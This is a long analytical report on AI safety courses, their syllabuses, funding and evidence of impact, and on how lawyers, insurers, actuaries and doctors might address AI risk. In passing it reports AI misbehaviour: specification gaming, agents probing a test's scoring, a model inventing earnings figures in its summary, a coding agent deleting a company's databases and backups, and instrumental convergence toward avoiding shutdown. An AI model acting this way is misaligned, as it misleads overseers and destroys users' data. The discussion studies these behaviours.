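2. The first weekly session is for introductions. Members of the group explain what they hope to get out of the course.
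3. In each of the next eight weeks, everyone spends two to three hours on the reading, then joins a facilitator and the rest of the group for a two-hour video call. They begin with how AI works and an overview of catastrophic risks.
4. For the last four weeks, each person works on a project. It can be a short report on some effect of AI, or a critique of a claim about AI safety that the person disagrees with. The group still meets weekly to compare progress.
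5. Participants show one another the finished projects. Those who attended the first phase and handed something in receive a certificate.

*AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) describes in more detail what people do on such calls, though for a more technical BlueDot course. In one regular exercise, think-pair-share, people consider a question alone, discuss it with a partner and then report to the group. In another, they teach each other parts of the material. Participants said the discussions helped them understand the reading, meet people and keep up with the work, since somebody would notice if they hadn't done it. A couple found the session plans repetitive by the end.

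AGI Strategy ends with a smaller task than the Center's course, in which participants write something about AI. AGI Strategy participants choose a focus, read more about it and plan what to do next. BlueDot Impact allowed 70 minutes for this in its April 2026 timetable. Participants can also write a one-page summary.

The certificates are easy to overrate. According to CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, they commonly require attending 80% of sessions, reading the textbook, and completing a final project or its equivalent. This takes effort, but an employer can't tell from the certificate whether the holder could explain why some experts reject the whole argument for catastrophic AI risk.

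### One idea without the mathematics

Specification gaming happens when a system satisfies its goal as written but not as intended. Leaf's lesson on it is subtitled "How AI Can Turn Your Wishes Against You". MIT AI Alignment covers it under "outer alignment", which concerns the gap between the goal people intend and the one they write down. Hendrycks calls much the same thing "proxy gaming". A teacher can explain the idea with a toy example and some addition.

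A cleaning robot might earn one point for each piece of litter it drops into a bin. If there are ten pieces on the floor, the designer expects the robot to collect them, score 10 and stop. But the robot can score another 10 each time it tips out the bin and collects the same litter again. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more points, so over many trials the robot learns to tip out the bin. It does this without any ill will towards its owner, so the subtitle about wishes is memorable but slightly misleading.

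The class can then try to repair the rule:

- Take away 5 points for each tipped bin. Tipping still pays, because the robot loses 5 points and then earns 10.
- Take away 20 points. The robot leaves the bin alone and tears up newspapers to make more litter.
- Give points only when a camera sees a clean floor. The robot pushes the litter under the sofa or covers the lens.

Each rule rewards something the designer can measure instead of what the designer wants. Learners can compare this with the experiment in which human feedback made AI systems more convincing but no more correct. The evaluators in that experiment had the same role as the camera. For a harder exercise, a class could debate whether the agents' attempt to work out the test's scoring in the Hugging Face incident was specification gaming, bad security or both.

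The idea doesn't explain the agent that kept running to the coin's old position. The points already rewarded what its designers wanted, which was collecting the coin, so changing them would not have helped. Moving the coin around during training might have. This problem is called goal misgeneralisation, and MIT AI Alignment covers it in a separate unit. People can understand the difference without equations.

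The robot example supports only the first step in the argument about loss of control, that training can leave a system with a goal nobody intended. To explain how such a goal could lead to catastrophe, courses add instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Leaf's lesson on it comes directly after the one on specification gaming. Reynolds, in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, lists about 80 minutes of material for a week of BlueDot's 2023 alignment course that covered both misspecified rewards and instrumental convergence. Researchers have seen misspecified rewards many times, but instrumental convergence is largely a prediction about systems that do not exist yet. Beginners who learn about them together may not notice that the evidence for instrumental convergence is much weaker.

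Some material is hard to simplify. In BlueDot's 2024 alignment course, participants gave their highest ratings to the resources on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is doing by examining its internal parts. They also complained about the week on this topic more than any other, and several found the reading very difficult. A non-specialist can learn in an afternoon what interpretability researchers are trying to do, but judging whether a particular result would catch a deceptive model takes much longer.

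### What the syllabuses include

AGI Strategy and the courses from the Center, MIT and Leaf all cover what drives AI progress, how people might lose control of AI or misuse it, and what governments and companies could do. The rest varies:

- The Center draws heavily on older fields, such as safety engineering, economics and game theory. That should suit an engineer or an economist who wants to start from something familiar.
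- MIT AI Alignment includes tort law, the law on compensation for harm, and US export controls on China.
- BlueDot covers authoritarianism alongside loss of control and biological misuse.
- Leaf has lessons on deepfakes and on bias in current systems.

BlueDot deliberately says little about present harms in its courses. Jones (2024), in *Why we run our AI safety courses*, accepts that discrimination, scams and disinformation matter, but explains that BlueDot concentrates on catastrophe because far more people already work on these harms, many of them have partial solutions, and society can usually recover from them. Jones adds, correctly, that other courses cover them. FE News' *UNESCO launches first free course on Coursera* describes a nine-hour course on privacy, transparency, sustainability and human autonomy. The Tab's *University of Bristol launches free online course* (2026) describes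 a four-week course on the basics of AI, its risks and its environmental impact, which takes three hours a week and requires no coding or mathematics. Someone who wants to understand AI in general would probably do better to start with one of these courses.

Syllabuses also change quickly. In April 2026, participants in one unit of BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course could explore power concentration, gradual disempowerment, pandemics or the collapse of critical infrastructure. By September, BlueDot had reorganised the unit around loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, and had added a session on the Hugging Face incident. These changes keep the course up to date, but people who took it in the spring may have learned rather different things from those who took it in the autumn.

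The courses leave some room for sceptics. BlueDot's September syllabus has a session called "Examining the objections" near the end of the fourth of five units. Leaf has lessons on expert views on extinction, on whether people could simply unplug a dangerous AI, and on the debate about a pause. The Center lets participants use their project to argue against a claim they reject. No unit title in the MIT syllabus mentions objections, though the discussions may raise them. None of the syllabuses has a whole unit on the view that AI is a normal technology, the most developed alternative to the warnings.

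When a course presents objections may matter as much as whether it includes them. In the AI Impacts survey, arguments for the risk persuaded people less when counterarguments appeared beside them, but people taking AGI Strategy go through three units before they reach the objections. The course's web page is even more one-sided. Under the heading "What leaders are saying", it quotes four people, including Amodei and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, none of whom suggests that the danger is exaggerated. A facilitator could easily correct for this by having each group read Narayanan and Kapoor in the first week and argue their side.

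### Who pays, and why

BlueDot grew out of courses run by a Cambridge group linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, designed the curriculum for its 2022 alignment course. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that advises the foundation Good Ventures, has supported BlueDot since July 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact general support 2024* (2024). It later recommended a much larger grant of $25.6 million over three years, which Good Ventures lists under building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks. By contrast, Bristol's course received a £50,000 donation from alumni and some money from a national research hub.

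The funders and BlueDot are open about wanting more people to work on AI safety. BlueDot calls AGI Strategy "a launchpad for your AI safety career" and describes its more advanced course, *Technical AI Safety*, as "a talent pipeline, not just a course". Staff look for promising participants during the course, introduce them to people who are hiring, and offer grants to those who want to start a project.

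Other providers have similar aims. *Field Building Projects* lists educational resources among the Center for AI Safety's ways of encouraging newcomers to join the field. In *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, Edson invited political scientists on the Center's behalf to take the winter 2025 course so that they could apply their skills to AI safety. Judging by their titles, about nine of Leaf's 59 lessons cover careers, degrees, competitions or other ways for students to help.

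The pressure to recruit grew in late 2026. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez told listeners to switch careers now if they fear that superintelligence is a year or two away. Rodriguez admits to having hedged when asked about this in the past, and says that has stopped.

A course that aims to recruit people can still be accurate. Medical schools want their students to become doctors, and people who think a danger is real have the strongest reason to explain it well. But medical students have usually decided before they apply that medicine works, whereas many people take these courses to find out whether the warnings are true. They should know that the organisers have already made up their minds. The Foresight Institute's *We made a course about AI, the future & hope* announces a free course with the opposite starting point, in which learners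 design hopeful futures. That starting point also influences what people will take seriously.

### Who enrols and who finishes

BlueDot says it has trained 12,000 people. It doesn't define "trained", so the total could include both people who finished a 25-hour course and people who spent 90 minutes on the self-paced one. The *Better Futures Fellowship* reports 2,361 applicants and more than 1,000 participants over 11 runs of various AI safety courses. Participants gave an average score of 8.97 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend the course, but this may be too high because people who dislike a free course tend to leave before anyone asks them.

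Jones's review of the June 2024 alignment course reports that attendance had fallen to 67% by the eighth session. Half of the participants submitted a project, up from 36% in March 2024 and 17% in February 2023. Judges rated 56% of the projects as high quality, so 28% of participants produced a high-quality project. Jones thinks the rise in submissions came from changes to the project phase, such as templates, weekly goals and keeping people in the same group. If so, organisers can do quite a lot to reduce dropout, although a different intake might also explain part of the rise.

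BlueDot had chosen these people. In 2022 it offered places to 342 of 450 applicants. By 2024 it was paying for advertisements. Those on LinkedIn cost £76 per application and £228 per accepted applicant, so it accepted about one in three of the people who applied through them. More people would probably drop out of a course open to everyone.

There is less evidence about what participants learned. Jones says they picked up the material very well, based on interviews, exercises, projects and facilitators' reports. Most interviewees could recall the gist of the main techniques. BlueDot did not compare scores on the same test before and after the course, so it is unclear whether some participants already knew much of the material. Jones is less satisfied with participants' skills and motivation, and calls them "okay, but not excellent" in the review. Jones thinks participants commonly failed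 to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks.

That last judgement shows why a provider's own assessment is awkward to use here. Someone who understood the argument and rejected it could look much like someone who never understood it. In a fairer test, participants would state the best case for and against the warnings, and a well-informed sceptic would get full marks.

Participants' own accounts are independent of the provider, but they mostly come from people who finished the course, since those who drop out early seldom publish their reflections. *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy course*, by someone who works on science and innovation in Nigeria, praises the course for treating AGI as a matter of incentives, coordination and institutions as well as technology. This is good evidence that a person outside the usual centres of AI research can benefit from the course.

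### Would they have changed careers anyway?

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows the careers of the 342 people who received an offer that year. BlueDot estimated that 18 of them worked on AI safety when they joined. It later searched for all of them online, sent out a survey in January 2024, and found 123 working on AI safety roughly full-time, or 36% (BlueDot gives 37%), up from 5%.

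BlueDot rightly doesn't credit the course with all 105 of the extra people. When they applied, 85 already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot believes the course helped them find good jobs sooner. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career, and BlueDot thinks most of them would not be in the field otherwise.

| | People | Share of the 342 | Cost per person |
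|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who moved into AI safety | 105 | 31% | About £1,400 |
| Those with no such plan beforehand | 20 | 6% | About £7,500 |

The costs are based on BlueDot's figure of roughly £440 per student. Even £7,500 would be cheap for a new researcher in a field that is short of them, but the estimate depends on BlueDot's judgement of what each of the 20 would have done without the course. One of them might have applied for the same job anyway after reading the articles that appeared when ChatGPT came out.

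People who apply for a course on AI safety are already unusually interested in it, and those who finish are more interested still. Because of this self-selection, they would have been more likely than their neighbours to enter the field even without the course. Comparing the same people before and after doesn't solve the problem, because other things also changed between 2022 and 2024. BlueDot itself notes that there are now far more opportunities in AI safety, so some of the 105 may have wanted such a job all along and had to wait for an opening.

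Surveys of former participants add another bias. *C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses a survey from MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, and warns that successful and engaged alumni were much more likely to reply, and that what they credit to the programme is only their own opinion. BlueDot reduced this bias by looking up everyone in the 2022 group, but it could not do the same when it asked people how much the course had helped. An archived copy of BlueDot Impact's home page claims that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. That figure depends on who decides what is impactful, and it has no comparison group either.

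A controlled comparison would need more suitable applicants than places. BlueDot could then choose among them by lottery, so that those admitted and those rejected would be equally keen and qualified on average. Researchers would test both groups before the course, just after it and six months later, and look up everyone's job after two years. They would include everyone offered a place, even those who dropped out. Whoever decided which jobs count as AI safety work should not know who had taken the course.

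The trial would have to be large. If 20 of the 342 careers changed because of the course, then 36% of the group ended up in AI safety when about 30% would have done so anyway. Researchers would need roughly 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. If the course had caused all 105 moves, about two dozen in each would be enough. A provider that has trained 12,000 people could manage the larger number over several rounds. The two-year wait is a harder problem, because applicants who lost the draw could join another group or take the Coursera version.

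A cheaper option would use the scores BlueDot gives applications. Applicants just above the cut-off for a place should be very similar to those just below it, so a sudden difference in their later careers would probably be due to the course. This works only if staff stick to the cut-off.

Career changes are also the wrong measure for most non-specialists. A teacher who takes AGI Strategy and returns to the classroom able to explain why experts disagree has gained something, but doesn't add to BlueDot's count of people in AI safety jobs. Some months after the course, researchers could measure that kind of benefit by giving participants a news report about an AI incident and asking which of its claims the evidence supports.

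## Why are professional bodies being asked to take part?

A teacher who finishes a course on catastrophic risk can explain the argument to other people, but has almost no say in how companies build or sell AI. A hospital's lawyer can at least hold up a contract. People who want the professions involved make four arguments:

1. Professionals control steps that companies depend on, because they write contracts, audit systems, price insurance and sign off designs. *What lawyers can do for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names liability and insurance as ways to change how AI companies behave. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from a Washington think tank, goes further and calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI use in the United States.
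2. Professional codes put the public above the client. The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2025), in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, appeals to fields in which public welfare has to trump business motives.
3. Laws on frontier AI will fail unless the people who carry them out can judge technical claims. *AI safety policy needs to train legal practitioners*, by the head of legal at EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI systems, makes this case.
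4. The public may believe a doctor or an engineer sooner than an AI company. Doctors who campaigned against nuclear weapons relied on this. BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, similarly argues that professional standards would help people trust those who work on AI.

### A hospital buys an agent

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to handle referral letters from family doctors. The agent reads each letter, checks the patient's record, decides how urgent the case is and books an appointment. The hospital buys the agent from a software vendor, which pays a frontier developer for the underlying model. The vendor reports that the agent handled 300 test letters without a dangerous mistake.

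Even if that is true, it doesn't show much. An agent that makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of cases would still get through 300 letters without making one about one time in 20. If the hospital receives 2,000 letters a week, that agent would make about 20 dangerous mistakes every week. The calculation also assumes that the test letters resembled real ones. The vendor may have used unusually tidy letters, tested the model without its access to patient records, or finished testing before the developer updated the model.

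| | Usual question | Question from someone who knows the limits of the tests | What the hospital might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Who pays if patient data leaks? | What happens if the developer replaces the model after we sign? | Notice of each new model, and a right to refuse it |
| Insurer | Does the hospital use AI? | What can the agent do without a person's approval? | Fewer permissions, in return for cover |
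| Auditor | Does the vendor have a certificate? | Which version did the testers examine, and who paid them? | A new test on the hospital's own past letters |
| Clinical safety lead | Has the vendor listed the hazards? | How many urgent cases could it miss before anyone noticed? | A clinician checks the agent's decisions |

Lawyers probably won't ask how an AI model's behaviour might change unless someone prompts them. *AI Safety Law-a-thon*, the announcement of a 2025 event that paired lawyers with AI researchers, claims that most law firms concentrate on intellectual property and privacy. It says they overlook that a change in the model's behaviour could wreck a contract six months after signing. The organiser suspects this from working in the industry and has no survey to support it. The announcement also names documents that lawyers should learn to demand, such as "red-team logs", the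 records of attempts to make a model misbehave.

For the insurer, much depends on what the agent can access. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live databases and backups of a company, PocketOS, in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) explains that cyber insurance is usually written to cover intrusions, so a policy may not pay when a company's own agent destroys records using valid credentials. A $5 million policy may also pay the hospital only $500,000 for a claim involving AI.

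The auditor should compare the agent's account of its work with the logs of what it did. An auditor who read only the summary from the OpenAI model that made up earnings figures would not have known they were invented.

In England, NHS standards require the hospital to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, and to assess a new IT system's risks before it goes live. The officer could insist that a clinician check every letter. At one minute each, 2,000 letters a week would take 33 hours, which might cancel the saving the hospital wanted from the agent. Checking only the cases the agent marks as routine would take less time and still catch most of the dangerous mistakes, which are mainly urgent cases marked as routine.

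### How far does this reach the developer?

The vendor can easily restrict the agent's permissions, because it wrote that part of the software. It can promise notice of a new model only if the developer notifies the vendor. The developer has many customers and its own standard terms, so one hospital has very little bargaining power. CSIS describes how caps on vendors' liability shift losses to the companies that use AI, and from them to consumers.

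Hospitals would do better if they all asked for the same thing. A developer might readily agree to write up its safety tests, since it can do so once and give the document to every customer. Changing how it trains a model is far more expensive, and no hospital's contract is likely to make it do that.

A purchase contract also has no effect on a system that nobody has bought, such as the agents in the Hugging Face incident. One commenter on *AI safety policy needs to train legal practitioners* argues that if very powerful AI is close, governance will matter only at a few companies. The lawyer who wrote the post replies that law firms advising banks, telecoms companies and investment funds can steer money towards developers with safer models. That works only if the firms can tell which models are safer, and the 300 clean letters show how hard that is. Professionals who work inside frontier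 companies, or who audit them under the kind of legislation Amodei proposes, would have much more direct influence than the hospital's staff.

### Insurers' exclusions

The best evidence that an outside profession can influence the use of AI comes from insurance. Verisk's ISO unit writes the standard wording that much of the US market uses. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes:

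- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation).
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the policyholder's products and completed work.

The hospital's agent would probably count as generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from an association of insurance agents, quotes a definition that covers any system that learns from data and can create content or responses. But a patient harmed by a missed referral would normally claim against the hospital's malpractice insurance, which these general liability exclusions don't alter. Other insurers want broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley's proposed wording would bar claims over "any actual or alleged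 use" of AI, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. But insurers with permission to exclude AI may never do so. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, told Jergler that nobody would know how widely insurers use the exclusion forms until policies came up for renewal. In August, Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying what their policies cover. In October, the chief executive of Marsh, a large broker, described "very limited claim activity to date" and warned that broad exclusions would cause confusion (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create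 Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

CSIS argues that, for many businesses, losing insurance for an activity amounts to a ban on it. This is plausible for a hospital but much less so for a frontier AI developer. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds, but neither stopped developing AI for lack of insurance.

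The exclusions are also weak evidence of whether insurers expect a catastrophe, because insurers withdraw when they can't work out a price. According to CSIS, generative AI fails three of the nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable, because insurers don't know how large losses could be, how often they will occur or what their customers are doing with the technology. They also worry that thousands of businesses rely on the same few models. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 claims from an error by one AI provider.

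Insurance already leaves out most catastrophic harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects almost all existing policies to exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. A company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, while Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Developers in a mutual would have a financial reason to watch one another's safety practices.

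Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are much more doubtful, because insurers have had over 20 years to make companies' computers safer and have largely failed. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, and they set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so careful companies saved little money. The lawyers insurers supplied after a break-in sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the record came up in court. Schwarcz and Wolff would start with compulsory incident reporting, which would at least give insurers and governments some data. Trout accepts that the market won't deliver the full benefit without a law, so all three agree that insurers are unlikely to restrain frontier developers on their own.

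### Do the codes cover remote harm?

The National Society of Professional Engineers, a US body, requires its members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If a client or employer overrules an engineer in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify them and any other appropriate authority. The wording doesn't limit how many people the danger affects or how soon it must arrive, so it could cover a society-wide catastrophe. But the code applies to engineers' professional work, and most people who build AI don't belong to the society or hold an engineering licence.

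Lawyers have a much weaker duty of this kind. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, they may reveal a client's secrets "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". States adopt their own versions, and most allow disclosure without requiring it. The official example is a client who has released toxic waste into a town's water supply, so the rule can cover harm to many people, including later harm. But few lawyers would call a 10% chance of extinction, which other experts dispute, "reasonably certain". So the claim that professional codes put the public above the client is mostly wrong for American lawyers.

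US actuaries must act "to fulfill the profession's responsibility to the public", but this doesn't settle what they should do when a client wants something else. A case in Marshall (2025), *Actuarial involvement in climate and sustainability work*, a review for the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), suggests an answer. An insurer asked actuaries for a credit risk model based only on historical data, with no allowance for trends. The actuaries agreed because the work was exploratory, but persuaded the client to let them state that the missing factors were important. An actuary who prices a hospital's policy could similarly state that the price ignores a failure affecting every hospital that uses the same AI model. That would be honest, but it wouldn't make such a failure less likely.

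### Who carries out the law?

Experience with European privacy law casts doubt on the idea that better-placed professionals will make laws work. Since 2018, the law has required many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who must have expert knowledge, work independently and report to top management. *AI safety policy needs to train legal practitioners* recounts that in 2023, 25 authorities examined more than 17,000 responses about the role and found that some officers lacked enough resources, expertise or independence, and some had no reporting line to top management.

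The same people are now taking on AI governance. In a survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, more than half of the respondents designing AI governance were building it on their privacy programmes. The post's remedy is to teach these practitioners the basics of AI safety, and its author has been helping to organise a seminar for them.

Another privacy professional objected in the comments that a data protection officer can only advise, so a company can ignore the advice. Enforcement was also weak, and better training would not have solved either problem. Ireland's regulator imposed about €4.04 billion in fines over six years but had collected only about €20 million by January 2026, partly because companies appealed.

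The argument is more convincing for laws that require expert judgement, such as the proposed Frontier Act, which includes independent evaluations. An official deciding whether a test supports a developer's claim needs to understand the test, and so does a judge hearing an appeal.

### Do people trust professionals more?

Trust depends heavily on the profession. In a Gallup poll of late 2024, 76% of Americans rated nurses' honesty and ethics highly, compared with 53% for doctors and 17% for lawyers. People may also believe a doctor is honest without believing the doctor knows anything about AI.

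The conservatives in Engagious's July focus groups saw AI executives as unreliable messengers. Nobody seems to have tested the same script with a doctor or an engineer delivering it instead, which would be a cheap and useful experiment. Professions can also lose trust during a public controversy. Roy Perlis and colleagues found that trust in US doctors and hospitals fell from about 72% in April 2020 to 40% in January 2024, a period that included the pandemic.

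### Doctors against nuclear war

In 1961 doctors in Boston founded Physicians for Social Responsibility. The next year the New England Journal of Medicine published their account of what a thermonuclear attack would do to the city's people and hospitals. In 1980 two cardiologists, the American Bernard Lown and the Soviet Evgeni Chazov, helped found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. They argued that medicine would have almost nothing to offer survivors of a nuclear war, so doctors had to help prevent one.

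Established professional bodies followed. In 1981 the American Medical Association resolved to inform the president and Congress of the medical consequences of nuclear war. In 1983 the British Medical Association reported that the National Health Service could not cope with the casualties from a single one-megaton bomb. It found independent scientists' casualty estimates more realistic than the Home Office's lower ones. The report was useful whatever people thought about disarmament, because it corrected a claim that civil defence planning depended on.

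The international doctors' group won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, and two years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Nobody can say how much the doctors contributed to that treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev met them and praised them, but he also had an expensive arms race to escape, Reagan had his own reasons to negotiate, and millions of other people were protesting. The world's stockpile of warheads kept growing until about 1986. The doctors did change what official medical bodies said, and they probably caused some of the change in public debate.

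Doctors who warned about nuclear war also had an advantage that doctors who warn about AI lack. Everyone knew that nuclear weapons existed and what they had done to Hiroshima, so doctors could describe burns and radiation sickness from their own field. But people disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe. The closest medical equivalent would be a study of how hospitals would cope if someone used AI to help create a pandemic.

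### Actuaries and the climate

Climate change is a closer precedent for professions that mainly advise companies. The IFoA supported the aims of the Paris Agreement in a 2021 statement and set out its own policy goals in 2022. It has also issued three risk alerts, optional ethical guidance and a series of research reports, and introduced a course with a certificate for qualified actuaries.

In Marshall's review, 82% of respondents said actuaries did more climate work at their organisations than three to five years earlier, and the rest said they did about the same amount. 57% thought actuaries had a high impact on their own organisation's approach, but 63% described their impact on clients as medium. These are members' opinions of their own influence, in a review that the IFoA ran itself, and people who work on climate were probably more willing to take part.

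In at least one more specific case, two research reports influenced the reasonable worst case in a stress test to 2050 that a participant's company built. But several participants said that their clients mostly acted because a regulator required it. One wrote that "real change comes about when clients are forced to do something more". The Bank of England had published its expectations of banks and insurers in 2019, two years before the IFoA's statement, although actuaries had been working on the subject for years by then. The IFoA can fairly claim to have prepared its members for the work, but it has much less evidence that it created the demand.

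Some insurance executives now want actuaries to take a similar role on a wider range of risks. At the Asian Actuarial Conference in August 2026, Anusha Thavarajah of Allianz urged them to "shape" risks as well as price them, for instance by persuading policymakers to keep people from living in flood-prone areas, according to (Re)in Asia's *Amid increasing uncertainty, actuaries urged to ‘shape’, not just price, risk* (2026). Speakers mentioned AI mainly as something that changes cyber risk and that actuaries must supervise in their own work, rather than as a potential catastrophe the profession should help prevent.

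### Should AI engineers need a licence?

Chinmayi Sharma proposes instead to turn AI engineering into a profession, so that the people who make the product have duties, as well as those who buy or insure it. Engineers would need standard training and a licence to build commercial AI products, and they would have to follow technical and ethical standards. The profession would regulate itself, and engineers who fell below the minimum standard of care could lose their livelihood.

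Sharma's main example is also medical. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of AI tools for tasks such as diagnosis, some in under four weeks. Later reviews found that developers had made basic errors in training or testing the tools, and judged none of them ready for use with patients, although hospitals were already using some. Sharma argues that such errors would be malpractice in a licensed profession, and that engineers would be more cautious as a result.

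A licence could also help an engineer refuse an order. If every engineer in a country had to follow the same rules, a manager could not simply give the task to someone less scrupulous, though the company could still move the work abroad.

Sharma concentrates on harms such as bias, bad medical advice and chatbots that encourage suicide, and her scheme would be harder to apply to catastrophe. A licence for commercial products might not apply to internal models such as the ones OpenAI was testing in July. A profession also needs a standard of care to enforce. Reviewers could identify the errors in the COVID-19 tools because researchers already agreed on how to test a diagnosis, but there is no such agreement on how to align a superintelligence. An engineer could pass an examination on known hazards without knowing how to keep control of such a system.

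Voluntary licensing has already failed in software. An American council of licensing boards introduced a professional examination for software engineers in 2013 and withdrew it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. This suggests that the industry won't create a compulsory licence by itself, but it doesn't refute Sharma, who wants one. Licensing also carries a risk of regulatory capture.

### Objections to involving the professions

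Most lawyers and doctors know little about AI, and professional codes usually tell members to stay within their competence. The nuclear precedent suggests that professionals can reasonably speak about consequences in their own field. A doctor can say whether hospitals could treat the victims of an engineered virus, and an actuary can say whether insurers could survive thousands of linked claims. Medical or actuarial training doesn't make someone's p(doom) more reliable, so a professional body that published one would deserve criticism for going beyond its competence.

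Some members will object that their organisation should stay out of politics, and AI has become a partisan subject in the United States. Critics of the anti-nuclear doctors pointed out that Chazov was a senior Soviet official who had signed a letter denouncing the dissident Andrei Sakharov. The objection is strongest where people must belong in order to work, and voluntary societies have more freedom. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled that a compulsory state bar could not spend members' dues on political causes unrelated to regulating the profession, citing a campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze as an example. The ruling allows spending on discipline and ethical codes, so a bar could still teach lawyers how to negotiate a contract for an AI agent.

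Members may also disagree about the danger itself. In July 2023, two months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, BCS published an open letter that called AI a transformative force for good and denied that it was an existential threat. More than 1,300 people signed it. They chose to sign, so the letter doesn't show what most computing professionals believed, but it does show that a professional body's involvement won't necessarily help the people who asked for it. Yet BCS also asked for professional and technical standards, a code of conduct and properly funded regulation, which many people who fear a catastrophe want too. A professional body can therefore support such standards without settling the argument about extinction, though this agreement doesn't extend to a pause or a ban.

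The most serious practical worry is that professionals will produce paperwork that doesn't make AI safer. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to require symbolic safeguards that protect companies from lawsuits without reducing the risk from their AI, and the history of data protection officers is a similar reason for doubt. The hospital could easily add a page on AI risk to its purchasing form and change nothing else. The clinical safety officer's assessment could avoid this by setting a maximum rate of missed urgent cases and naming the person who must switch the agent off when the rate exceeds it.

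## What have professional bodies done so far?

Professional bodies have published a great deal about AI since 2019, and most of it is guidance for members on using AI in their own work. Some have also analysed AI as a danger to people outside the profession. Almost none has taken a public position on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

The table sorts 24 reports, resolutions, guides and conference sessions into these three kinds, according to the main purpose of each.

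| Profession | Members' own use of AI | AI as a risk to others | Public position on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuaries | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Lawyers | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Doctors | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Engineers and computing professionals | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Surveyors, architects and accountants | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 7 | 1 |

Two-thirds of the items are therefore about members' own use of AI. The only public position is the 2023 letter in which BCS denied that AI was an existential threat. Searches found no public position on that question from the other bodies, before or since the events of September 2026.

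The 24 items are English-language examples, not a random sample, and some could go in a different column. The actuaries' survey, for instance, was about losses to the respondents' own organisations. But members' own use would still be the majority unless at least four of its 16 items moved.

### The actuaries' survey

In January 2026 two North American bodies, the Casualty Actuarial Society and the Society of Actuaries, surveyed more than 350 people who work in insurance and financial services. Respondents chose from a list of 17 risks (Bean and Hall, 2026, *2026 Emerging Risk Survey Results*). "Artificial intelligence adverse outcomes" came first among emerging risks, which are those likely to matter most in three or more years. Financial volatility came second, followed by shifts in world trade, cyber events and demographic change.

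The AI category covers any loss to individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies from "intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI". This is broad enough to include both an insurer's loss from a chatbot that quotes the wrong premium and the ruin of an insurer by a swarm of agents that nobody could stop.

Some of the catastrophes that people fear from AI also fit other categories on the list. If a terrorist used a model to help design a virus, a respondent could reasonably count the losses under AI, biological weapons, pandemics (which include man-made pathogens) or "frontier technologies" (which include biotechnology). A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could count as a cyber event. The survey therefore shows that people in insurance expect AI to cost their organisations money, but not how many expect a catastrophe.

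Of the more than 100 respondents in senior roles such as chief risk officer and chief actuary, only 8% chose AI as the greatest risk for 2026, but 27% chose it for the longer term, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI and Geopolitical Shifts Top Emerging Risks for Insurance Industry in 2026* (2026). News coverage blurred this difference. Morgan (2026) begins *AI emerges as the biggest risk for financial leaders in 2026* by saying that leaders across a range of sectors all named AI as the top emerging risk for 2026, but later explains that life insurers were most concerned about financial volatility that year, and property insurers about extreme weather.

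Consulting firms were the exception, with 35% choosing AI for 2026. Judging by the percentages, that was probably six people out of 17. Dale Hall, who co-wrote the survey, told Morgan that these firms are among the first to use AI and would also suffer if clients cut back on consultants. Some may simply have been worried about losing business.

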